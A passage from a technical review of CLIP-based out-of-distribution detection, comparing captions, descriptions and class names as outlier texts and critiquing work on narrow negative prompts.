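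| Captions | 58.21 | 5.30 | 8.60 | 85.92 |

Captions do best on ImageNet-1K, descriptions on the two small lists, and words on birds. Park and colleagues conclude that outlier texts should be close to the known classes, descriptive and related to what is visible. The table is only weak evidence that longer texts work better, because the three kinds of text also come from different models and go through different filters. Captions score only 1.4 points higher than words on ImageNet-1K, and lower than words on two of the other three tests. In ANTS, very short descriptions did worse than longer ones, but that system describes suspected outliers instead of known-class images.

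The 15.6-point improvement of captions over real images on ImageNet-1K is also less impressive than it looks, because Park and colleagues took the real-image result of 73.80% from another paper, whose image network was not CLIP. Plain MCM has an FPR95 of about 43% on the same four sets without any training, so it is a better choice for someone with CLIP.

A fairer comparison in the same paper uses one network throughout, with ImageNet-20 as the known classes and ImageNet-10 as the outliers. Park and colleagues trained it with either the images or only the class names from each of the four far sets:

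| Source of outlier examples | Images (%) | Class names (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Textures | 29.80 | 19.60 |
| Places | 13.60 | 15.40 |
| SUN | 18.60 | 15.00 |
| iNaturalist | 36.20 | 13.40 |
| Average | 24.55 | 16.10 |

Without outlier examples, FPR95 is 21.49%. Class names help in every case, although each set has only 47 to 110 of them, for textures, scenes and plants, while many outliers are animals and vehicles. Short names can evidently be useful even when they are far from the outliers, at least for training a classifier.

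### Whether broad negative prompts do harm

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Positive and Negative Prompt Supervision Using Large Language Models*, argue that negative prompts often cover too broad a range of features and so pick up misleading information. To make theirs narrower, they ask a language model what distinguishes a tiger from a wolf, bear, leopard and lion, receive "striped fur", and write "a photo of a wolf, which has no striped fur". Such a prompt describes a known class by a feature it lacks, so it doesn't name an outlier.

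He and colleagues don't measure how much broad negative prompts hurt, because they don't compare them with narrow ones in an otherwise identical system. They remove either all the positive prompts or all the negative ones, and find that the negative prompts contribute more. Their full method beats CLIPN, whose prompts are less specific, by 1 to 8 points of AUROC with CIFAR-100 as the known classes. But it also trains on labelled images and uses a graph network to pass information from the prompts to parts of the image. Without that network, its reported results are slightly worse than CLIPN's, so narrower prompts alone don't explain the improvement.

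A simple, direct test would take an EOE list for birds and replace each generated species with its family, then each family with "bird". The score and temperature would stay fixed, as would the number of different names while there were enough to use.
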